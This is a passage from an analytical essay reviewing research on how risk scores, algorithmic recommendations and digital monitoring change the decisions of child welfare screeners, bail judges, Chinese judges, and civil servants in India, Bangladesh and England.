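Statistical studies of Allegheny have a similar gap because they analyse only the final decision, not the conversation that led to it. They can't show whether a screener agreed with the flag, asked a supervisor to drop the case and was refused, or didn't ask because they expected a refusal.

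These studies also do not measure whether screeners ever adjust the record to change a score. Screeners have less opportunity to do this than the Polish caseworkers did, but the score depends partly on whom the record lists as a household member or alleged perpetrator, and those details can change as a case develops.

Overrides also affect which families the county investigates. In the follow-up's data, screeners using the tool investigated 62 percent of reports involving a Black child and 53 percent of other reports. If the county had investigated only the highest-scoring families, the figures would have been 66 and 51 percent. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that a similar comparison by Cheng and colleagues is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without people. They prefer to compare decisions before and after the tool's launch, and on that measure the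 tool narrowed the racial gap by about 3 percentage points. Fogliato and his co-authors, whose data cover fewer years, found no clear change in the gap.

### A trial in which workers were free to ignore the score

The strongest evidence on how a score affects children comes from a Colorado county that had no approval rule. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial conducted there from November 2020 to March 2022, with 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers, led by at least one supervisor, met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a randomly chosen set of households, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's removal from home. For the rest, the software showed no score. Households that were reported again stayed in the same group.

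Managers encouraged teams to use the score, but nobody faced consequences for ignoring it. Teams still recorded it in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could. They discussed each report until everyone agreed, so a worker who doubted the score could tell a supervisor in the same meeting.

Grimon and Mills linked the children to statewide hospital records. When the score was available, hospital visits for injuries fell by 21 percent, from about 0.17 to 0.13 per child (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit that researchers associate with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The share of children in the worst 1 percent of that index fell from about 1.5 to 0.6 percent. Grimon and Mills had chosen the six measures in advance, but not the method of combining them or the focus on the worst 1 percent. The tool had no detectable effect on new reports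 or removals, and the trial was too small to rule out even large effects on removals.

Teams investigated about 30 percent of children with or without the tool, and a high score did not make an investigation more likely, as it would have if workers had complied mechanically. But teams with the tool chose different children. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6 percent when it did not. The children whom teams did not investigate also had somewhat fewer worrying hospital visits afterwards when the team had the score.

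The teams' notes suggest how this happened. With the score available, teams more often mentioned siblings and custody and used words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". The score summarised a family's history but took no account of the current allegation. It may have saved teams from having to piece the history together and prompted them to ask what had changed. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, including those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. Grimon and Mills can't rule out that seeing a score of any value would have reminded teams to consider the family's past.

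They also asked whether compulsory investigations for the highest scores would have helped. When teams worked without the tool, children who scored 20 but were not investigated went on to have a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. The figure was only about 0.1 when teams had the tool. Compulsory investigations might therefore have protected children when teams worked without the score, but would have added little once they had it.

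After the trial, the county made the score available for every family, and other agencies have since adopted the tool. Oregon dropped its own child welfare tool in 2022.

### How much does the approval rule explain?

Investigations of the highest-scoring families rose in Allegheny, where a supervisor had to approve dropping a case, but not in Colorado, which had no such rule. The approval rule therefore appears to have a strong effect. Rittenhouse and her co-authors, two of whom helped develop the tool, think that this rule, called the high-risk protocol, played an important part. They found that investigations increased mainly among families with scores of 18 or more, to whom the protocol usually applies. The racial gap in this group also shrank by 6 points, or 65 percent.

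But Allegheny's screeners did not decide in teams, and the Colorado workers had been trained specifically not to decide on the score alone. A second randomized trial also shows that decisions can shift towards high scores without such a rule. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) studied 4,752 reports in Northampton County, where supervisors themselves received the score and kept their discretion. Foster care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. The setting was not identical to the hotline, since these supervisors were deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny, but they apparently moved towards the score because it informed them.

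The earlier formula for the agreement rate gives a sense of how much the approval rule could explain in Allegheny. Before the tool, screeners chose to investigate 58 percent of the highest-risk families, which serves as an estimate of a, the share on which they would agree with the default independently. Afterwards the rate was 71 percent, so

0.71 = 0.58 + 0.42 × d, which gives d = 0.31.

The tool changed the outcome in about three of every ten cases where screeners would otherwise have left the family alone. This figure includes both screeners whom the score persuaded and those who didn't want to ask for approval. The approval rule probably explains less than half of the shift, since in the comparison of hidden and displayed flags, the flag accounted for at most about 4 points of a 12-point rise. The 41 mistaken flags suggest a larger effect, but from far fewer cases.

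A stronger test would compare families just above and just below the score at which the default begins. *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) used this method to study the effects of investigations. In the two months after a report, children just above such a threshold had fewer injuries and more preventive care, though their parents were more likely to go to jail. The method works only if the default changes at least some decisions. Fogliato and his co-authors rejected this method for their study because families with neighbouring scores may differ in important ways.

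Even a perfect comparison at the threshold would not isolate the effect of the approval rule, because the warning, the default and the approval requirement all begin at the same score. The age limit in the Allegheny rules may offer a way around this. A household with a score above 17 but no child aged 16 or under gets the high score without the protocol, so its screener can drop the case without special approval. There are probably few such households, and reports about 17-year-olds may differ from other reports.

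## Does an algorithmic recommendation protect judges from blame?

In Kentucky's bail courts, unlike on the Allegheny hotline, the recommendation was introduced after the risk label. Judges could already hear each defendant's label when a new law added the recommendation in June 2011. If their decisions then changed, the tool's prediction was probably not the reason. One possible reason is that the recommendation gave them someone else to blame.

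In the United States, a judge sets the conditions for releasing a defendant before trial soon after the arrest. Often the judge sets money bail, a sum the defendant must put up to leave jail. The judge is legally supposed to set the lowest bail that will bring the defendant to court and keep the public safe. A judge can make a mistake by releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime, or by jailing someone who would have done neither.

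A judge's mistake comes to light only if the judge released the defendant. *Who decides?* (McKay 2025), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, describes a man whom police in Kentucky arrested in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which he couldn't pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Nobody can find out whether he would have come to court if released, so the judge can't be shown to have been wrong. Even a few days in jail can make a defendant lose his job, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty, but these harms don't embarrass the judge as a new crime by a released defendant does.

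Voters elect Kentucky's bail judges, so these judges anticipate review largely from the public, unlike Chinese judges, whose superiors can receive automatic alerts.

### A recommendation added to an existing label

The main evidence on blame comes from *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), a study of bail decisions. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a court employee known as a pretrial officer phoned a judge and described the case, and the judge set bail within a few minutes. Before the call, the officer had calculated a risk score from twelve yes/no questions. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and not having a verified local address added 2. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The officer told the judge the risk level but not the total.

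House Bill 463, which took effect on 8 June 2011, did not change how risk was scored. Under the bill, the recommendation for everyone at low or moderate risk was release without money bail (which Albright calls lenient bail), and there was no recommendation for people at high risk. A judge who set money bail against the recommendation had to give a reason, but a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough.

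The recommendation was a large departure from existing practice. About 90 percent of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but judges had been giving lenient bail in only 32 percent of cases. To match that rate, the legislature would have had to recommend lenient bail only for scores below 4. The cut-off of 14 was therefore a policy choice and did not follow from the risk prediction.

Albright models a judge who worries about her reputation. Let p be the probability that a defendant misbehaves if she releases him without money bail, and B the blame she then faces. Let q be the probability that money bail keeps him in jail, and D the cost she attaches to jailing him. She sets money bail when

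p × B > q × D.

Suppose q is 0.5, D is 2 and B is 10. The judge then sets money bail when p is above 0.10. If the recommendation halves the blame for a release that goes wrong, B falls to 5 and her threshold rises to 0.20. Defendants whose risk she puts between 10 and 20 percent now get lenient bail, although her opinion of them hasn't changed. This is close to the model by McLaughlin and Spiess, in which a recommendation changes how much the official loses from an error as well as what the official believes. If the recommendation only repeated the risk level, a judge who already knew it would decide as before.

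### What happened on either side of the cut-off

Albright analysed about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. Lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from a base of 31 percent, for defendants at low or moderate risk, with no similar rise for those at high risk. The bill also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so Albright excluded those offences to keep the cases comparable.

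Albright also made a closer comparison, using defendants near the cut-off. Someone with a score of 13 has almost the same predicted risk as someone with 14, but the judge hears "moderate" for one and "high" for the other, and after the law only one of them had a recommendation. Judges could also treat the two groups differently because of the label itself, or because more of the defendants just above the cut-off had a previous felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, so Albright subtracted the gap in judges' decisions before the law from the gap after it.

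| Boundary | Gap in lenient bail before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high (label and recommendation differ) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low and moderate (only the label differs) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

The 6.2 points can't all be due to the recommendation, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which officers had previously been free to leave out of the call. The boundary between low and moderate risk helps to estimate the effect of this requirement, because the recommendation was the same on both sides and the gap there reflects the risk label. Before the law, that gap was about 80 percent of its later size (7.9/9.9), which suggests that judges had been using the label in about 80 percent of cases.

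The same ratio limits the label's possible effect at the higher boundary. If the whole earlier gap of 6.5 points came from judges who used the label in 80 percent of cases, the label's full effect would be 6.5/0.80, or 8.1 points. Extending it to the other 20 percent of cases would add at most 1.6 points. That leaves 4.6 to 6.2 points for the recommendation. Since judges gave lenient bail to 16 percent of defendants with a score of 14, this is an increase of 30 to 40 percent.

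The range is less certain than it looks. It is calculated as if each gap were exact, but the figures from before the law cover less than twelve weeks because Kentucky changed its scoring in March 2011. Albright's estimate for these marginal cases has also fallen, from 50 percent in the March 2024 version to 40 percent in the November 2024 version and then to the present range.

Albright also ran a check that doesn't depend on the cut-off, looking at people arrested for misdemeanours who scored zero because no risk factors applied to them. A judge could tell from a short phone call that such a person was low risk, so the label added almost no information. The share of this group given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

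### Learning, effort or the law?

These results make it unlikely that judges changed their decisions mainly because they learned a defendant's risk level from the tool. But they could have learned something from the recommendation itself. The levels rank defendants but don't give a probability, so a judge who heard "moderate" had to guess how dangerous a moderate-risk defendant was. When the legislature recommended release for these defendants, she might have concluded that they were safer than she had assumed. This explanation is less convincing for the misdemeanour defendants with a score of zero, whose low risk was obvious.

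It is harder to rule out that judges follow the recommendation to save effort. In the example above, suppose that the blame for a mistaken release stays at 10, but that setting money bail against the recommendation adds 1 to the judge's burden in time and explanation. She sets money bail when 10p > 1 + 1, so her threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.20 and she makes the same decisions as if the recommendation had halved the blame. The best argument against this explanation is that the real burden was so small. Adding a few words to a call that was already taking place is much less trouble than finding a manager in Croydon, although a judge who takes one short call after another may still prefer not to argue.

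The law itself could have had the same effect. According to *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, a Kentucky Law Journal article, the bill stated that people at low or moderate risk should be released without cash bail. A judge might have complied because she thought judges should do what the legislature asks, and discomfort about defying it would have affected her decision just as the extra effort did. The recommendation, the duty to give a reason and the legal presumption all began on the same day for the same defendants, so Albright's design can't separate their effects.

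Judges continued to set money bail for roughly half of the people whom the law recommended releasing. But some may have felt more bound than others, because a judge can take advice as an instruction even when no law requires her to follow it. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) reports a study of eight judges who used a different tool, the Public Safety Assessment. One of them said that judges had been asked to defer to it. Their training had actually told them that they kept the final decision, but that nobody could evaluate the tool if they never followed its recommendations.

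Judges' public statements don't settle the question either. Albright cites press reports that judges in New York City, during an attempt at bail reform, routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. A judge who felt bound by the law would say this, but so would one who could have set bail and wanted to be able to blame the legislature if something went wrong.

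Albright describes the Kentucky results as "consistent with" a change in the consequences of errors, which is fair. The results show that the recommendation did more than give judges a prediction, but it is an inference that it also protected them from blame.

### White defendants gained more than Black defendants

If protection from blame matters, a recommendation should have less effect on judges who doubt that it will protect them. The March 2024 version of Albright's paper contains some evidence of this. The recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. The two groups had received lenient bail at similar rates before the law, but afterwards white defendants were more likely to receive it than Black defendants with the same score.

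Most of this gap arose because judges responded differently from one another, not because individual judges treated their own Black and white defendants differently. When Albright allowed each judge to have a separate response to the law, the gap shrank by 75 percent and was no longer statistically significant. Judges with a higher share of Black defendants responded less, by about 4 points for every 10 percentage points.

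Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed places may expect harsher public scrutiny of lenient decisions, and so get less protection from the recommendation. The evidence is indirect, because nobody measured how much criticism the judges expected. The link with the racial make-up of a judge's caseload was also no longer statistically significant once Albright controlled for whether the county was rural, so some other difference between urban and rural courts might explain it. The 2025 version leaves the racial comparison out of its main text. Whatever the reason, the judges who were less willing to follow the recommendation served more of the state's Black defendants, so giving the same advice for the same score created a racial difference that had not existed before.

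### How long the change lasted

The share of defendants released without posting bail in Kentucky rose by 13 percentage points in the months after risk assessments became mandatory, according to the news site The Intercept (2020). It adds that judges who seem to disregard recommendations have reduced the tools' already limited success. Albright's data end in June 2013, just before the state replaced its scoring tool, so they can't show whether the change lasted beyond two years.

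The effect on how many people stayed in jail was smaller still. In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), the law professor Megan Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac found that Kentucky's reform had little or no effect on incarceration rates, although the tool recommended less incarceration for a large share of defendants. Judges varied widely in how closely they followed its recommendations. Incarceration probably changed much less than the use of lenient bail partly because many people who no longer had to pay would have found the money anyway. Albright's study ends with the bail decision, so it doesn't show whether the people judges newly released came back to court or committed crimes.

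Virginia, where judges received risk scores when sentencing people for felonies, provides clearer evidence of fading influence. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that the scores changed sentences but brought no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. In the 2019 version of the study, people with high scores received longer sentences and people with low scores shorter ones, but judges appeared to use the scores less over time. The tool was supposed to lower prison populations, according to "explicit instructions" mentioned in *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2021), an announcement of a talk by Stevenson.

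The declining use is a reason to doubt that judges had learned much about risk from the scores, since they would have had little reason to unlearn it. The decline fits the blame explanation if judges found that critics still held them responsible for their sentences. It fits the obedience explanation just as well, because judges may follow a new policy closely at first and relax once they see that colleagues who ignore it face no consequences.

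The Virginia study rules out that judges ignored the scores or applied them mechanically. It can't show whether judges learned from the scores or used them to protect themselves from blame, because judges received each new prediction and the accompanying advice together. A judge who learns from the scores will be harsher on high-scoring defendants and more lenient on low-scoring ones, and so will a judge who wants to be able to cite the score if a sentence later looks wrong.

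When judges departed from the advice, though, blame doesn't seem to have been their main concern. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, lists age, marital status, employment and race as robust predictors of these departures. In McLaughlin and Spiess's summary of the age pattern, judges resisted harsh recommendations for young defendants and lenient ones for older defendants. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so a judge who sentences one more lightly than the tool advises takes a considerable risk with her reputation. She may do so because she thinks young people deserve more mercy. Stevenson and Doleac likewise regard the departures as a sign that judges had aims besides reducing risk.

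### A randomized trial with little average effect

The Public Safety Assessment calculates a defendant's pretrial risk from nine factors, and more than 40 American counties use it. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai and colleagues (2020) analysed preliminary data from the first randomized trial of the assessment's effect on judges. The judge received the assessment in some cases, chosen at random, and decided without it in the others.

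The assessment had little overall effect on decisions. Some evidence suggested that it made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and more severe towards men it classified as risky. Imai and colleagues also found signs that its recommendations were harsher than necessary. If so, a judge who followed them to be safe would have jailed people needlessly.

Random assignment rules out the possibility that cases with and without the assessment differed systematically to begin with, which before-and-after comparisons such as Kentucky's cannot fully rule out. But a small average effect can hide larger effects that cancel out, for example if judges became more lenient towards women and more severe towards some men. The trial also tested the predictions and the recommendations together. If the recommendation protected judges who released some people but made it riskier to release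 others, the average would show neither effect.

A different tool might also have had more influence. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used data from the trial to simulate judges who pay less attention to a tool when it is less accurate. In these simulations, the measured effect on decisions was smaller when the tool was less accurate, and it also depended on how many of a judge's cases came with the assessment. These results come from an assumed model of judges rather than from observing them, but they are a reason not to treat one court's result as a limit for all courts.

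*Man and machine* reports that judges who received the Public Safety Assessment followed its recommendations 70 percent of the time. This is compatible with the trial's small effect because judges could have made most of the same decisions without the tool.

### When the recommendation covers the harsh choice

Kentucky's law protected judges only when they chose release. It gave them no advice about high-risk defendants, and they set lenient bail for those defendants about as often as before. This is mildly reassuring, because judges might have treated the absence of a recommendation as a warning.

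An explicit recommendation to detain someone is different, because a judge who releases him anyway faces more blame if the release goes wrong. In the earlier example, suppose the recommendation doubles that blame.

| Recommendation | Blame if a released defendant misbehaves | Judge sets money bail when the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 5 | 20 percent |
| None | 10 | 10 percent |
| Detain | 20 | 5 percent |

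The judge is equally worried about her reputation in all three rows. She would release a defendant whose risk she puts at 15 percent if the tool recommended release, but would set money bail if it recommended detention or made no recommendation. If she put the risk at 7 percent, she would set money bail only if the tool recommended detention.

Albright gives an example of the added exposure from Milwaukee, where a man who had received low bail committed a lethal crime. The district attorney faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail was out of line with the man's risk assessment. Albright also cites David Hausman's study of ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. ICE's release rate fell by half after its tool stopped recommending release. That drop would be expected if officials had lost their protection from blame, but ICE changed the tool's predictions at the same time,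 so officials may have been reacting to the new predictions.

Elections provide a better test, because they change how closely the public watches a judge without changing the tool or the law. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and defendants' misconduct before trial changed little.

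Learning and a sense of legal duty are unlikely to appear before an election and vanish after it, and overriding the tool would take about as much extra trouble in both periods. The timing is therefore more direct evidence of anticipated criticism than anything in the Kentucky study. It is less clear how much the recommendation mattered. Judges who wanted to look tough might have detained more high-risk defendants even without a tool, so their decisions could have matched its advice by coincidence. To find out, researchers would need to compare defendants of nearly equal risk just above and below the tool's threshold for recommending detention, and see whether the gap in their detention rates widens as the election approaches.

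## What do officials do when digital records let superiors watch every case?

Unlike Kentucky's elected bail judges, Chinese judges answer to superiors in their own court, and software can alert those superiors to an unusual judgment even if nobody complains.

Chinese judges once had to get a superior's approval before issuing a judgment. This let court leaders shape cases they had not heard, and it led to corruption and improper interference. From 2015 the Supreme People's Court removed the approval requirement and made judges answerable for life for the quality of their decisions. It then worried that judges working alone would treat similar cases differently. The Diplomat's *Why Are Chinese Courts Turning to AI?* (2019), by two founders of a Chinese legal website, describes the policy the court adopted instead, "similar judgments for similar cases".

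### A warning when a judgment stands out

Under this policy, a judge must search for similar cases before ruling, with help from software that matches the case against a database of past judgments. If the judge's ruling conflicts with an earlier one from the same court or a higher court, the court president and the head of the judge's division are supposed to start supervising the case. In some courts, the software automatically sends the judge's superiors a warning when a judgment differs significantly from similar ones. In early 2019, courts used these warnings mainly to check criminal sentences.

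Luo, in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, describes alerts that come earlier, while the judgment is still a draft. Some platforms also propose a correction. A judge who wants to keep the draft must first justify to court leaders why it departs from past judgments. As in the British visa offices, disagreement triggers review, but here the disagreement is with past judgments rather than a risk rating.

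An invented example shows how such an alert could affect sentences. Suppose sentences in similar cases average 36 months, and the software alerts the judge's superiors to any sentence below 30 months or above 42. The judge assigns a loss of 1 to each month between the sentence she gives and the one she thinks right, and a loss of 8 to explaining herself to her superiors.

| Sentence she thinks right | Loss if she gives it | Loss if she gives 30 months | What she gives |
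|---|---|---|---|
| 28 months | 8 | 2 | 30 months |
| 24 months | 8 | 6 | 30 months |
| 20 months | 8 | 10 | 20 months |

When the judge thinks a sentence should be between 22 and 30 months, she raises it to exactly 30 to avoid the alert. She accepts the alert for sentences below 22 months, because raising them to 30 seems too unjust to her. If many judges did this, their sentences would cluster just inside the limit, with a gap beyond it. Researchers with access to sentencing records and the alert settings could look for this pattern. It would be harder to see if judges didn't know where the limit was, since they would probably stay well inside it.

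The official argument for the policy is that it is unfair for two people who committed the same crime to get different sentences because they had different judges. China Justice Observer summarises an article in which two judges of the Supreme People's Court noted public complaints about "different judgments for the same case". A warning could also draw attention to a judge who had taken a bribe or given in to a local official.

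Luo objects that the alerts create "a presumption against independent reasoning" and that court authorities, rather than the law, often define which cases count as similar. In the Diplomat article, judges who had used the early systems said the matches were not precise enough to be of much use. A warning based on a bad match would take a judge as much effort to answer as one based on a good match. The same judges said that experienced colleagues didn't need the software but that inexperienced ones were willing to learn from it. New judges might therefore follow the matched cases because they trust them, while experienced judges might do so to avoid having to explain a different decision.

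### Platforms that also record the supervisors

Some Chinese courts have built platforms that monitor cases from start to finish. *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* (Papagianneas, 2023) studied two that the judiciary had chosen as models for other courts, one from the high court of Jiangxi province and one from the intermediate court in the city of Yibin.

The Jiangxi platform screens each new case and flags four types for a court leader: group disputes that may affect social stability, difficult cases with a significant impact on society, cases that may conflict with an earlier decision, and cases in which someone has reported misconduct by the judge. Previously, staff reported such cases as they saw fit, and leaders learned of some too late. The leader must now choose a supervisory measure on the platform, which records the choice. The platform also has 41 "integrity risk nodes",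 points in the process where it sends a warning if it detects a procedural error. A higher court may use the resulting data to evaluate the judges and their leaders.

Yibin's platform sorts cases with a decision tree and leaves leaders even less room to avoid a record, because it logs both a failure to respond to a flagged case and a decision not to supervise it. It can also warn the court one level up. Papagianneas (2021), in *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems*, adds that the platform can freeze a case until the supervision requirements are met and the court president lets it continue.

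Judges in Yibin can also request supervision with a click. A judge might do this because the case is hard or because she wants a superior to share the responsibility. The court evidently expected some judges to have the second motive, since it allows leaders to turn down requests so that judges can't pass on their work.

Both courts designed their platforms partly to restrain their leaders. Under the new rules, leaders may not change a judge's ruling directly. If they disagree, they have to refer the case to a meeting of judges or to a committee and record that they stepped in. Surveys of courts conducted before these platforms existed found that leaders avoided recording their interventions, even lawful ones. A record could lead to a formal investigation that would endanger everyone involved, and leaders had enough power over judges' careers to dissuade judges from making a record.

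The duty to record interventions also made leaders think twice before intervening, and some neglected supervision for fear that it would be called interference. A low number of recorded interventions could therefore mean that leaders were leaving judges alone, or that they were giving instructions in person. The platforms are supposed to solve this by making it impossible to handle a case anywhere else, but they can't record conversations in person. In Yibin, a leader who ignores a flagged case now leaves a record as well, so a cautious leader may supervise cases that she would otherwise have left to the judge.

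### Evidence that judgments have changed

Most of what Papagianneas reports comes from documents that court officials wrote for other officials. These are good evidence of what the courts wanted but not of what happened, and he states that he can't show how the platforms affect judges. The Jiangxi court did admit that some local courts rarely used the platform. It also admitted that judges were reluctant to object when a higher court reversed them, although the platform invites them to reply, and that the higher judges disliked their "talking back". Reversals count against a lower court in performance rankings, so its judges had a reason to defend their decisions. Their reluctance to do so suggests that a formal right to disagree has little effect when the person they would be disagreeing with can affect their future.

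Luo concludes from fieldwork in courts that judges increasingly start from the outcome the software recommends and then look for precedents to support it. One provincial high court described the change as a move "from person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". Judges in a Jiangsu province court described software that drafts whole judgments as offering "multiple-choice justice". These accounts make conformity plausible, but they don't establish how many judgments would have been different without the alerts.

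Judges in Shanghai accepted 75.8 percent of the sentences that prosecutors recommended with the help of AI, compared with 65.6 percent of those recommended without it, according to the European Chinese Law Research Hub's *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (2026). The AI-assisted cases also took 23 percent less time. Researchers who did fieldwork with the prosecutors found that it was very hard for them to depart from the AI's suggested sentence once it was on the screen.

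The ten-point gap has several possible explanations. The AI may have brought prosecutors' recommendations closer to the sentences judges would have chosen anyway, which would be an improvement. Prosecutors may have used the AI more often in simple cases, where judges rarely disagree. Or judges may have accepted standard sentences because these were unlikely to attract their superiors' attention. Only the last explanation involves anticipated review. To isolate it, researchers would need to compare similar recommendations in courts with and without deviation warnings.

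In *Rethinking China's emerging case law system*, Xu (2025) analysed more than 10,000 judgments from 2019 to 2021 and disputed the common view that the Supreme People's Court's official model cases (Guiding Cases) bind other courts in practice. Courts may therefore follow precedent less closely than the policy documents suggest, though a model case puts a very different kind of pressure on a judge than an alert sent to the judge's own superior.

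Judges in Shenzhen, who use an AI system that dozens more cities will adopt, handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before (Zheng, 2026, *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*). That is about three cases every working day, and the figure does not measure whether the judgments were better or worse. A judge working at that speed would find it hard to take the time to defend an unusual sentence.

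### Officials who improved before anyone reported on them

Field experiments in India and Bangladesh provide firmer evidence of the effects of monitoring, because the researchers chose at random which officials to monitor. Neither experiment involved software that recommended decisions, so they measure the effect of being watched separately from the effect of receiving advice.

In May 2018 the Indian state of Telangana began giving farmers cheques worth 4,000 rupees (about $55) for each acre they owned, to help them buy seed and fertiliser before the monsoon. Agricultural officers handed out the cheques at village meetings. For *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring* (2021), Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues worked with the state government to select 122 of the 498 officers at random. On 2 May, the head of the agriculture department told these officers by video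 that a call centre would phone at least 100 farmers in each of their areas. The callers would ask whether and when the farmers had received their money and whether anyone had demanded a bribe. The officers' supervisors would see the results.

The order of events makes this an unusually clear test of anticipated review. Officers began distributing cheques on 8 May, the calls started on 29 May, and the department sent out the reports on 9 July. By then, farmers had cashed 95 percent of the cheques they would ever cash. The difference between monitored and unmonitored areas was largest on 25 May, at 2.8 percentage points, four days before the first call. The officers were responding to reports they expected, much as Friedrich thought British diplomats responded to objections they expected from Parliament.

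In the unmonitored areas, 69 percent of farmers cashed their cheques before the monsoon arrived and 83 percent did so eventually. Monitoring raised these shares by 2.4 and 1.3 percentage points. The second increase means that 7.8 percent fewer farmers went without their money. The effects are modest, but the calls cost only 3.6 cents for each additional dollar that reached a farmer. Even the unmonitored officers were under some scrutiny, because they recorded the cheques they gave out and the banks recorded the cheques farmers cashed.

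Muralidharan and colleagues found no sign that officers concentrated on farmers the call centre could reach. The state had phone numbers for only 61 percent of farmers, so an officer who cared only about the report could have neglected the rest. Yet farmers without a listed phone gained about as much as those with one, and the wait for their money fell by more. One likely reason is that a well-run village meeting serves everyone who attends, so an officer would have had to go out of her way to help only the farmers with listed phones.

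The officers also had few ways to improve their measured performance without doing their work better. The call centre got its information from the farmers, and Muralidharan and colleagues measured the results from bank records, which the officers did not control. The case favoured monitoring in another way, because the government had told officers to put the cheques ahead of their other tasks that month. They therefore had less opportunity than usual to neglect work that nobody was measuring.

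### Faster offices and bigger bribes

The experiment in Bangladesh lasted longer and covered officials with more to hide. New landowners there apply to a local land office to update the official record. A junior civil servant runs each office and can approve, reject or delay the application. The government allows 45 working days, but offices outside the trial's monitored group met this limit for only 56 percent of applications. Many applicants also pay bribes.

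For *Information Systems, Service Delivery, and Corruption*, Mattsson (2025) randomly chose about half of 311 land offices and sent them monthly scorecards for up to 16 months. Each scorecard showed how many applications the office had finished within the time limit that month and how many were overdue. It compared both numbers with the average for other offices and included a thumbs-up or thumbs-down symbol. Copies went to two supervisors, one of whom wrote the official's annual appraisal.

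The scorecards raised the share of applications finished on time by 6 percentage points. Almost all the improvement came from offices that had been slower than the median. The share rose by 11.5 points in those offices and by about 1 point in the faster ones. The effect did not fade during the experiment. Slow officials had good reason to worry about the scorecards, because those who received them were 17 percentage points less likely to have been promoted a year or more later than slow officials who did not.

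Mattsson had expected bribes to fall, since people often pay to avoid delays. Interviewers asked applicants at 112 of the offices how much a person like them would normally pay. Their answers averaged 6,718 taka, or about $80. Mattsson estimated that the scorecards raised this amount by 15 percent. The increase could be due to chance, but the results rule out a fall of more than about 4 percent.

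The increase came from the offices that were already fast. Bribes there rose by 2,069 taka, or 38 percent, although the service got no faster. Bribes in the slower offices showed no clear change, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a rise or fall of about a quarter.

Mattsson's explanation is that a good scorecard gives an official a reputation to spend. A simplified version of his model shows how. Suppose that an official's visible speed earns her a standing of S with her supervisors, and that every unit of bribes, b, lowers her standing by 1 because people talk. She values the bribes themselves at b and her remaining standing at K × ln(S − b). The logarithm means that each further unit of standing is worth less to her than the last. She takes bribes until one more unit would cost her as much as it brings in:

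1 = K/(S − b), which gives b = S − K.

Suppose an official's standing before bribes (S) is 10 and the standing she wants to keep (K) is 6. She takes 4 in bribes. If the scorecard shows her supervisors that she is fast and raises S to 12, she takes 6 and still has a standing of 6. If it shows that she is slow and lowers S from 10 to 8, she can cut her bribes to 2, or she can work faster until S is back at 10 and keep taking 4. The slow offices in Bangladesh appear to have done something like the second, working faster while continuing to take bribes.

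The model fits the results, but the evidence for it is indirect. Mattsson did not measure reputation, and the difference in bribes between fast and slow offices is only marginally significant (p = 0.09). He considers other explanations, such as officials using their scorecards in negotiations with applicants, and can't rule all of them out. He finds it unlikely that applicants were paying more for better service, since bribes rose only where service had not improved.

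Officials could also have cheated on the measure itself by letting in fewer applications, selecting easy ones or neglecting paper applications. Mattsson looked for each of these and found no large effects. Decisions also did not cluster just before the 45-day limit, as they would have if officials had worked only to meet it. There was some evidence that the faster offices wrongly rejected more applications, possibly because applicants refused to pay the higher bribes.

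### Social workers and the seven-day clock

Social workers in England and Wales, unlike the officials in Telangana and Bangladesh, wrote the record their superiors saw. They used the Integrated Children's System, a national computer system that led them step by step through a child's case and timed each step. After someone reported a concern about a child, the social services department had one day to decide how to respond. If it chose an initial assessment, the social worker had seven days to complete it and was supposed to see the child in that time.

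In *The Chiasmus of Design*, Wastell, White and Broadhurst reported on a study of 15 assessment teams in five local authorities. From 2007, the researchers spent about 240 days observing and analysing everyday work. They also held interviews and read case files. In one authority, coloured traffic lights showed workers how much time they had left. In another, senior managers planned to print weekly graphs of how many targets staff had met, with tables exposing individual failures.

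Staff met the targets in ways that looked like finished work in the system. If seven days was not enough, some logged the assessment as complete but kept the case open while they found out more. The researchers considered this one of the safer shortcuts, because the child still got attention. Other shortcuts were riskier. The assessment form was typically ten pages long, and in all five authorities workers had learned to fill in the front and back and skip the middle, which covered the child and the family. They also copied text from one child's record to a sibling's.

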